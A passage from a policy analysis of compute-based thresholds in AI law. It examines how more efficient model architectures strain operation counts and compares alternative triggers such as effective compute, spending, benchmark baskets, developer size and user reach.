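Her examples from released models show that parameter count is a poor guide to capability, but they are much weaker evidence about training compute. She notes that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% of the parameters. But the laws set their thresholds in operations, and a small model can take as many operations to train as a large one. By the 6ND formula, training Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations.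 A model with 180 billion parameters would reach the same total after only 670 billion tokens.

Hooker also objects that no government has justified its choice of number, and that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. A poorly specified count is also easy to manipulate. The operation count leaves out anything that makes a model safer, so the law treats two models trained with equal compute alike even if only one had safety training. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with those for low birth weight and for obstacles near airports, where good evidence links the measurement directly to harm.

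Some of these criticisms are dated, since Hooker wrote at a time when no released model met the American threshold and the European Commission had not yet published its counting rules. The central worry remains that a given capability requires less and less compute, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes as the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of regulation. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) extends the worry to the compute used to run a model.

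### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede much of this. Training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still defend the threshold, but only as an initial filter. When a model crosses it, regulators should get information about the model and the company should have to investigate its dangers. The findings should then determine which protective measures the company must keep.

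The principle is to base light, reversible duties on a crude measurement and reserve burdensome, lasting ones for a precise measurement. Heim and Koessler give examples from other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site more thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although having that many users doesn't prove that a platform is harmful.

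Using the threshold to trigger tests instead of a ban answers several of the critics' points. An imprecise number then does less damage, and the tests can take account of safety training, which the operation count can't. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece on the news site Transformer, argues that the alternative, testing every model directly, would be expensive. Regulators would have to demand thousands of evaluations of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, and start-ups would find the cost hardest to bear.

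But a filter of this kind corrects only one of the two errors. If a weak model crosses the threshold, the tests show that it is weak and the regulator can relax its duties, but nobody tests a capable model that stays below, so that mistake goes uncorrected. The opinion piece accepts that a filter based on compute might miss some dangerous models and considers this an acceptable tradeoff.

The EU AI Act also imposes more duties than a filter strictly needs, since providers above the threshold must reduce risks and secure their models as well as test them. Heim and Koessler think the Act can still work as they propose if the codes of practice adjust these measures to the test results. Until then, a provider whose weak model crosses the threshold must do more than run a few tests.

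Heim and Koessler reply that architecture affects capability much less than compute does, and that any break in the relationship between compute and risk is likely to be gradual. The multipliers measured for linear-time models and hybrids fit this view, since a factor of two is modest compared with the differences in compute between small and large developers. Yet a year later, in the JRC study, Heim and his co-authors pointed out that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, which could leave a regulator who counts on gradual change unprepared.

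### Whether developers spend what they save

A developer who discovers a more efficient architecture can make the same model for less or a better model for the same money. Erben and colleagues say the industry has tended to choose the better model. If so, the most advanced models stay above the threshold however efficient they become.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of what happens next. They write performance as

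p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money invested in compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. A better architecture raises f_a. This has an "access effect", because more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", because each developer gets more performance from its existing budget.

The table applies this to four developers who all switch to a design that needs half the compute and keep their budgets unchanged.

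| Operations used | Capability before the switch, as transformer compute | Capability after the switch | Above the European threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | yes |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | yes |
| 7.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | no |
| 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | no |

The order of the developers hasn't changed, and the threshold still identifies the two best models. But the third developer now has a model as capable as the second one's was before the switch, and the law doesn't cover it. Reinvestment keeps the threshold useful for finding the most advanced models, but it doesn't help the law cover every model at a given level of capability, and the access effect makes that harder.

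With a twofold multiplier, the first aim may not depend on reinvestment. An unofficial estimate suggests that GPT-4.5 took between 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 operations. If so, a developer could match it with half as many and still be above both thresholds. Getting below the American threshold would take a multiplier of three to six, and getting below the European one would take at least 30.

Reinvestment is an industry habit that could change. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that models may stop growing if larger ones are no longer worth the investment. They also describe a case in which developers keep reusing the same pre-trained models and improve them with post-training that takes little compute. This would break the link between compute and capability, and they say it would invalidate compute-based regulation entirely. They saw no sign of it in the data on growing training runs. GPT-5,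 which probably took less compute than its weaker predecessor, looks like a partial example, although Epoch AI expected total compute to start rising again soon.

Even if the habit lasts, its protection is temporary. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the largest investors and then to spread. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Oversight of the largest developers gives governments and companies time to share information and build defences. In cybersecurity, for example, defenders could use a leading model to find weaknesses before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may favour the attacker so much that a better model is little help to defenders.

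### Designation below the threshold and rebuttal above it

European law has a separate remedy for each error. The European Commission can use Article 51(1)(b) to designate a capable model below the threshold as a model with systemic risk. Under *Article 52*, it may do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel. *Recital 111* describes this power as a complement to the threshold, for models with capabilities or impact equivalent to those the threshold captures. A hybrid trained with 0.75 × 10^25 operations fits that description if it matches a transformer trained with twice as many.

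The criteria for designation in Annex XIII (Prighter, *Annex XIII*) begin with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the amount of training compute. Estimates of cost, training time or energy can substitute for the compute figure. An efficient model would look unremarkable by these measures, because cost, time and energy usually fall with the number of operations. The Commission would have to rely on other criteria that Heim and Koessler list, such as the model's capabilities and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

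A model's capabilities can be measured only once it exists, and its users can be counted only after its release. Designation can therefore bring a model that the threshold missed under the law, but it can't give the Commission early warning, which is one of the main advantages of counting operations. The Commission also has to notice the model first. It needn't rely on published benchmarks for this, because it can ask any provider of a general-purpose model for technical documentation, including the compute used and the design.

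In their reply to Hooker, Erben and colleagues argue that regulators don't need to lower the threshold when smaller models become dangerous, because the Commission can designate those models individually. This is convincing for a few exceptional models. But if an architecture that needs less training compute became standard and dozens of dangerous models fell below the threshold, the Commission would have to assess each one, and the threshold would no longer save it much work.

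A provider whose weak model exceeds the threshold can contest the presumption, but the notification is often due before training starts, when there is no model to test. Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider could instead compare the planned architecture with existing models. The developer of a pure linear-time model might point to the poor recall of similar designs, though this would help only if recall mattered to the capabilities in question.

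It is unclear whether the Commission had used its power to designate models, or accepted a rebuttal, by October 2026, so it is also unclear how well these two remedies correct the threshold in practice.

The definition in Senate Bill 53, the law California passed, excludes any model below the compute threshold, however capable it is. Some versions of an earlier Californian proposal, Senate Bill 1047, would also have covered models with similar capabilities to those above the threshold. The Transformer article calls that clause "a bit of a fudge" but defends it.

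### Models that do too well for their compute

Some models may also be below the threshold only because their developers report too few operations. Erben and colleagues propose looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Their method reverses the usual forecast. A regulator estimates a model's loss from its benchmark scores, then estimates its compute from that loss, and investigates if the result is much higher than the reported figure.

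An efficient architecture would produce the same signal as false reporting. The three models below are equally capable, but the new design needs half as much compute as a transformer.

| Model | Compute implied by benchmarks | Reported operations | Operations performed by the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, reported correctly | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| New design, reported correctly | 1.5 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 |
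| Transformer, reported at half | 1.5 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

Benchmarks can't separate the last two models, but records of chip use can, as long as they include measured utilisation.

A twofold difference in efficiency would probably go unnoticed anyway. Pimpale and colleagues found a typical error of about 10 percentage points when they predicted scores from compute. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, raising a score from 50% to 60% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 takes about eleven times as much compute. A model would therefore have to appear about eleven times as efficient as expected for its score on such a benchmark to differ from the prediction by one typical error. Steeper benchmarks, or an average of many, would make the check more sensitive, but it would still require up-to-date models for comparison because data and methods keep improving.

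The check may be more useful for finding candidates for designation than for catching dishonest companies. A model that performs far better than its reported compute would suggest deserves attention whether its provider filed a false report or found a way to get a capable model from operations presumed harmless under the threshold.

### How counting rules influence design

Thresholds reward techniques that use fewer operations, as Erben and colleagues warn, but developers of linear-time models already have a reason to use fewer, because it lowers training costs. The law mostly adds to that incentive. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, so halving a run of 1.5 × 10^25 operations would save roughly $5 million before any saving on compliance. The law adds pressure mainly for developers close to the threshold, some of whom might accept weaker recall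 to stay below it.

The pressure can also discourage useful methods that have a high compute count. Erben and colleagues give the example of merging, in which a developer combines separately trained models into one. The compute used to train all of them could count towards the total, even though the merged model's capability grows by much less. Some companies routinely merge parallel branches of a training run, so a carelessly written rule could discourage them from using an ordinary engineering technique.

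Separate thresholds for different kinds of model create problems of their own. Executive Order 14110 set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Hooker pointed out that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total, and that some general models already had biological abilities without falling under the rule. A special threshold for linear-time models would be just as easy to avoid, since a developer could add one layer of self-attention and call the model a hybrid.

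## What a threshold could measure instead

A separate threshold for each architecture would be easy to avoid, so a regulator who wants to correct for architecture may do better to change what the threshold measures. The main candidates are operations adjusted for efficiency, compute relative to the largest training runs, spending, test scores, the size of the developer, and how much people use the finished model. The measures closest to capability are available only after training. Most of those available earlier share a flaw with the operation count, because a more efficient architecture lowers them too.

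### Effective compute

Effective compute states how many operations a reference method would have needed to produce the same model:

effective compute = operations performed × efficiency factor.

Effective compute is the number of training operations multiplied by the architecture's efficiency relative to a standard transformer. A hybrid trained with 7.5 × 10^24 operations and an efficiency factor of 2 has an effective compute of 1.5 × 10^25. That puts it above the European threshold of 10^25, along with the transformer it matches. Heim and Koessler rate effective compute as a somewhat better indicator of risk than the plain operation count.

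Somebody has to measure the factor, and experiments are affordable mainly at small scale. Suppose a regulator measures a factor of 2 at about a hundredth of the threshold, but the true factor at the threshold differs from it by a ratio of 1.4 in either direction. That is the largest change the published xLSTM exponents imply over a similar range. The regulator would use the measured factor of 2 and apply the duties to the new design from 5 × 10^24 operations.

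| True factor at the threshold | Operations that match a transformer trained with 10^25 | Error from using a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 7.0 × 10^24 | covers weaker models, from 5.0 to 7.0 × 10^24 |
| 2.0 | 5.0 × 10^24 | none |
| 2.8 | 3.6 × 10^24 | misses equally capable models, from 3.6 to 5.0 × 10^24 |

If the factor has grown to 2.8, the correction is still worth making, because it reduces the error from 2.8-fold to 1.4-fold. If it has shrunk to 1.43, the correction achieves almost nothing, because the plain count is wrong by a factor of 1.43 in one direction and the corrected count by 1.4 in the other.

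The factor also depends on which measure the regulator uses to compare models. Olmo Hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens than its transformer counterpart to reach the same loss, but 49% fewer to reach the same score on the MMLU exam. If those savings held at a larger scale, a hybrid trained with 6 × 10^24 operations would have an effective compute of 9.2 × 10^24 by loss, which is below the European threshold, and 1.2 × 10^25 by MMLU, which is above it. On a test of recall, the factor could be below one. In the experiments on extracting information from documents, a transformer trained with less than a third of Mamba's operations did far better, so Mamba's factor on that test would be under a third.

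Heim and Koessler consider effective compute based on loss no better a guide to risk than training compute. They are right that it can make a technical measure look like a measure of real-world ability, but their judgment seems too harsh where architectures differ, because effective compute at least corrects for how many operations each design needs to predict text equally well.

The factor also depends on when the model is measured. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would. A model's factor could therefore be many times higher after post-training than before it. Researchers haven't agreed on when to measure, or on whether the model may reason step by step during the test.

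Companies can make these choices more easily because they have their own models and data. For instance, a developer might repeat its safety tests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold since the last round. Heim and Koessler pointed to early safety policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (2023 and 2024) as ones in which companies could use effective compute to decide when to test. It is unclear how much the companies' current policies still rely on it.

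Heim and Koessler advised against using effective compute in regulation for now. Outsiders would need confidential details to check it, and publishing the figures could reveal a company's technical progress to competitors. They still called it highly promising and thought a standard version might one day serve as the "GDP per capita" of AI performance.

A regulator could also pay for its own measurements. Erben and colleagues ask whether the authorities could fund ablation studies, which change one part of a training method at a time, though they describe such evidence as prohibitively expensive at the frontier. They estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. At that rate, training one transformer and one hybrid would cost about $14 million at the European threshold of 10^25 operations and about $140 million at the American threshold of 10^26. A single pair of runs wouldn't settle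 which design is more capable, because each needs its own tuning.

### A threshold tied to the largest runs

Instead of correcting the count, lawmakers can let the threshold move. Erben and colleagues describe a rule that sets it one order of magnitude below the largest known training run:

threshold = largest known run / 10.

The rule keeps up with growing training budgets without new legislation. But it assumes that the largest run produces one of the best models, and OpenAI's recent models show how that assumption can fail. If GPT-4.5 set the threshold, the unofficial estimate of its compute would put the threshold between 3 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5, the stronger model, would be right at the threshold if it took a tenth as much compute as GPT-4.5, and below it if it took slightly less.

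Differences in architecture cause a similar problem. Suppose the largest run is a transformer trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold, a tenth of that, is 4 × 10^25. A competitor's hybrid trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls below it, even though, with a multiplier of 2, the hybrid matches a transformer trained with 6 × 10^25. If the leader then adopts the hybrid design and halves its run, the threshold drops to 2 × 10^25. It then covers the competitor's model, but also weaker transformers that were previously exempt.

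Erben and colleagues see other drawbacks. Developers would struggle to plan, because the threshold could move during a training run of two to six months. A leading company could also influence the threshold through what it discloses. To make the rule less sensitive to any one run, Erben and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to the overall growth trend of leading models instead.

They propose instead that people review the threshold regularly. Reviewers would consider how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient training has become. They could also consider measured multipliers for new architectures. Since training compute has grown four- to five-fold a year, a threshold meant to last six months should allow for about a doubling. Regulators could make emergency changes after a breakthrough, and publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds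 so that developers can plan.

The executive summary of the study recommends two reviews a year, but a later chapter leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. The two can be combined, and a permanent body would have more time to develop the expertise to judge a new architecture. Erben and colleagues want regulators to lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower number would also cover many older models. A regulator could avoid that by exempting models developed before a certain date, but this would make the rule more complicated.

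Setting the threshold to cover the ten to twenty leading models, as they recommend, also requires a reliable count of models. In their forecast of how many would exceed 10^25 operations at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, the confidence intervals ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. With that much uncertainty, a regulator can't set a threshold once and expect it to cover the intended number of models.

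The European Union had not adopted the proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 by July 2026. When the Joint Research Centre (2025) announced the collection of studies, it said only that the findings were "expected to inform" policy, and the studies carry a notice that they don't represent the Commission's position. If the threshold had grown as fast as training compute since the Act entered into force in August 2024, it would have passed 10^26 after about a year and a half.

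Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the threshold but sets no timetable. Heim and Koessler criticize the article for listing "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason for an update. Better hardware lets more developers afford 10^25 operations, but it doesn't change what a model trained with 10^25 operations can do.

California's Department of Technology, by contrast, must review the state's definition every year. President Biden's executive order, while in force, also required the Secretary of Commerce to update the federal threshold regularly.

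### Chip time and spending

A threshold could instead count the hours that chips spend on training. This requires no formula for attention and no decision about which parameters are active. On Nvidia H100s at 50% utilisation, as in the Commission's example, 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours.

Architecture affects this measure through utilisation. If a new design achieved 25% utilisation, perhaps because its software was less mature, its developer would reach 5.6 million hours after only 5 × 10^24 operations. A developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could also perform about twice as many operations in the same time. Each new generation of chips would have a similar effect, so the regulator would have to keep a table that converts hours on one chip into hours on another.

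Money avoids the need for such a table, since faster chips usually cost more per hour. But Erben and colleagues estimate that the price of an operation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year. Starting from their estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations and treating it as a 2024 price, the effect looks like this:

| Year | Cost of 10^25 operations | Operations that $7 million buys |
|---|---|---|
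| 2024 | $7.0 million | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 2026 | $3.8 million | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 2028 | $2.1 million | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2030 | $1.2 million | 6.1 × 10^25 |

A threshold set as a fixed sum of money therefore works like a threshold in operations that rises slowly and automatically. A law aimed at leading models needs a threshold that rises, though this one rises too slowly to keep up with training budgets. For a law aimed at a fixed level of capability, a rising threshold moves in the wrong direction.

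When a law sets both an operation threshold and a cost threshold, the cost threshold alone can determine which models it covers. New York's original bill required both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. At $7 million per 10^25 operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost threshold would have determined coverage from the start. By 2026, it would have exempted models trained with up to about 2.6 × 10^26 operations.

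A threshold based on spending also fails to account for efficient architectures, since training costs less when it takes fewer operations. A broader definition of cost could capture more of what makes a model capable, such as expensive training data, failed experiments and skilled staff. Erben and colleagues object that nobody has settled which of these to include, and that estimates of training cost are already very uncertain. They consider a cost threshold feasible but see little advantage in it.

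### Tests of capability

The most direct approach is to test what the model can do. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, suggest combining several benchmarks into one score. Their basket has six:

- MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with ten possible answers to each question
- GPQA-diamond, questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
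- the hardest level of the MATH problems
- HumanEval, a set of programming tasks
- a 50-task selection from SWE-bench Verified, for agents that write code
- a reduced version of MLE-bench, for agents that do machine-learning engineering.

They find the weights with principal component analysis, a method that looks for the combination of scores along which existing models differ most. For each benchmark they subtract the average score of the models in their table, m, and divide by the spread, s. The combined score is then

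score = Σ w × (x − m) / s,

where x is the new model's result and w is the weight that the analysis gives to that benchmark. With more than 30 models and the first four benchmarks, this simplifies to

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25,

with each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1. The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator chooses. For their example they took OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. An invented model with results of 75%, 50%, 70% and 90% would score 1.73 and count as having high-impact capabilities.

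This formula doesn't include an operation count, so two equally capable models get the same score whatever their architecture, provided the benchmarks cover the abilities in which they differ. These six benchmarks may not, because none was designed to test recall from long documents, the main weakness of pure linear-time models, though working on existing code may involve some of it. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the benchmarks to be as diverse as possible, and a regulator could follow that advice by adding a test of long-range recall.

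The proposal would save money by testing models in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The others must score at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH to move on to the remaining benchmarks. These percentages are illustrations, but any early cutoff can miss a capable model with uneven abilities. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro, 80% on GPQA-diamond, 90% on MATH and 95% on HumanEval would score 2.98 on the full formula, far above GPT-4o, yet its testing would end at the first stage. New architectures seem more likely than familiar ones to produce such uneven results.

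Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose replacing a benchmark once the three best models come within one percentage point of its maximum, and updating the basket, the threshold and the test instructions every six months. In 2025 they already thought HumanEval might no longer distinguish between leading models. GPT-4o is now far behind the leading models, so their threshold of 0.99 is useful only as an example.

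A company can also make its model look weaker than it is. The invented model above could get below 0.99 by losing about 23 percentage points on GPQA-diamond alone. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for reputation to discourage this, since customers would also see the low score. They would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the result, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to detect it. If the regulator got a much better result with the method the company claimed to have used, the regulator's result would count.

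Honest testers can also underestimate a model. A better set of tools nearly doubled the share of software bugs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed. Hobbhahn and colleagues specify the prompts, the number of runs and the basic tools for agents. This makes scores comparable but doesn't show the most a model can do. They argue that comparing models is enough for their purpose, but that is true only if the standard tools suit every architecture about equally well. A linear-time model that can search and reread its files may need tools that a transformer doesn't.

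A general score also differs from a test for danger. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) review the frameworks that companies published, which concentrate on abilities such as helping to make weapons, attacking computer systems and acting autonomously. They warn that this focus leaves out harms such as large-scale discrimination. A threshold based on risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, would cover both these harms and the dangerous abilities. But risk estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe vary so widely that they may not give a clear line.

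Heim and Koessler think capability forecasts are still highly unreliable, so a law that relied only on tests would lose the early warning that a count of training operations provides.

### The size of the company

A law can also base its threshold on the developer, as the American state laws already do in part through their revenue tests. A regulator could make revenue or research spending the main trigger, with duties for every advanced model the company builds.

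Accounts exist before a training run starts, and auditors know how to check them. The trigger also wouldn't depend directly on architecture, because a large company remains large when it replaces transformers with hybrids. If it converts an old transformer into a linear-time model, nobody has to decide whether the result is a new model or how many of the original's training operations to count. Erben and colleagues expect such questions to get harder as companies update models continuously and build them from parts of other models.

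A company's size is a poor measure of how capable any particular model is. A large retailer might train only modest models, while a start-up with billions from investors might have a leading model and almost no revenue. Research spending would be a better measure than revenue for the start-up. Either measure can miss a small company that uses an efficient architecture to build a model that only large companies could afford before. The law would also have to count affiliated companies together, or a developer could avoid the threshold by moving its research into a separate firm.

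### How much people use the model

Inference compute can mean either the computation behind a single answer, which shows how long the model reasons, or the total for all users, which mostly shows how popular the model is. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, notes that a single request takes far less computation than training, but the total for a widely used model can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

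The 70-billion-parameter transformer used earlier took 6.8 × 10^24 operations to train, and it uses about 1.4 × 10^14 to produce a 1,000-token answer. Answering would use as much compute as training did after about 49 billion answers, or about seven weeks at a billion answers a day.

A threshold on the computation used for one answer would treat architectures even less equally than a training threshold. An answer of 131,072 tokens takes this transformer about 4.1 × 10^16 operations and a linear-time model of the same size about 1.8 × 10^16. A threshold of 3 × 10^16 would cover only the transformer, although both answers are the same length. The developer also doesn't control the total computation, since customers decide how long a model runs and how many attempts it makes.

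Enforcement would be hard outside the large cloud services. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and found that 15 relied on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a well-resourced state running the model itself, and most of the evidence came from four large vendors. Enforcement would largely miss people who run an open model on their own computers. Monitoring individual requests also raises privacy problems that records of training runs don't.

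A simpler threshold would count users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, whether through an app or through software that connects to it. It proposes that providers report a model's reach once it passes a set level. The aim is to catch risks that come from wide use, such as the effects of a biased model, even if the model isn't especially capable. This fits the AI Act, since Recital 111 lists significant market impact due to reach as a separate ground for systemic risk.

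A threshold based on user numbers works the same way for any architecture. An efficient architecture could even make a model more likely to reach the threshold, since a model that costs less to run can serve more people. But users can only be counted after a model's release, so the threshold would miss some of the worst cases. Heim and Koessler point out that a thief could steal a dangerous model before it is released.

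### The candidates compared

For comparison, the table includes the operation count that thresholds use now. Entries for measures that Heim and Koessler rated draw on their ratings, which they describe as a first pass. The other entries follow from the arguments above.

| Measure | Known before training | Checkable from outside | Stable across architectures | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, fixed threshold | yes | largely, from chip records | no | mostly |
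| Effective compute | only as a forecast | partly, with confidential data | partly, if the factor holds at scale | depends on the test behind the factor |
| Threshold tied to the largest runs | yes, but the threshold can move | largely, if leading developers disclose their runs | no | less so, as disclosures affect the threshold |
| Chip time or spending | yes, as a budget | largely, from bills and cloud records | no | partly, as companies can shift costs |
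| Capability tests | no | yes, with access to the model | yes, if the tests cover the right abilities | no, models can underperform |
| Developer's revenue or research spending | yes | yes, from accounts | yes, but tells little about one model | partly, if the law counts affiliates |
| Inference compute | no | partly, through cloud companies | no | no, users can run open models privately |
| Number of users | no | partly | yes | mostly |

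No measure does well in every column. Company size comes closest, but it is among the least informative about what a model can do. Capability tests are among the most informative about that, but they do worse in the other columns.

### Combining measures

Two measures can make up for each other's weaknesses, but the effect depends on whether the law requires both or either. The state laws impose their heaviest duties only when both the compute and revenue thresholds are met, which spares small companies but can't bring in a model that the compute threshold missed. Under European law, a model can qualify by crossing the compute threshold or by being designated by the Commission, so the law can cover a capable hybrid that stays under 10^25 operations.

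Heim and Koessler consider it particularly useful to combine compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, or with user numbers to find the most widely used. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that a court could treat training compute as one sign of whether a developer should have foreseen harm, without applying a fixed threshold.

If compute only triggers tests, the trigger can be lower than the level at which the full duties apply. The largest multiplier in the controlled experiments was about 2.6, so a trigger at 3.8 × 10^24 operations would include a linear-time model that matched a transformer trained with 10^25. Heim and Koessler suggest a margin of about tenfold to allow for future improvements in post-training. That would put the European trigger at 10^24 and leave room for a much better architecture than any measured so far.

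The cost of a lower trigger depends on the tests it requires. Hobbhahn and colleagues would reject benchmarks that cost more than about $1,000 to run or take a skilled person more than three days. Six benchmarks within those limits would cost at most about $6,000, plus staff time. That $6,000 is less than 1% of the roughly $700,000 that a run of 10^24 operations cost in 2024. Testing of weak models would stop after the first benchmark. Requiring this of developers below the present threshold seems reasonable, but it would only be a general screening. Detailed tests for dangerous abilities take far more work.

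Under such a system, a developer might report its planned operations before training, as European providers above the threshold must do now. If the model used more than 10^24 operations, the developer would run the inexpensive benchmarks on the finished model, including one for recall from long documents. A model that matched the reference model would then get the detailed tests, and their results would determine which safeguards it needs. Models above 10^25 operations would go straight to the detailed tests, so that a developer couldn't avoid them by having its model do badly on a benchmark. A separate count of users would cover less capable models that are very widely used.

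The regulator would still have to keep the benchmarks and the reference model up to date, and a model trained with fewer than 10^24 operations would go untested unless its users or its results drew attention to it. But if an architecture halved the operations needed for a given capability, that change alone would no longer determine which models are tested.
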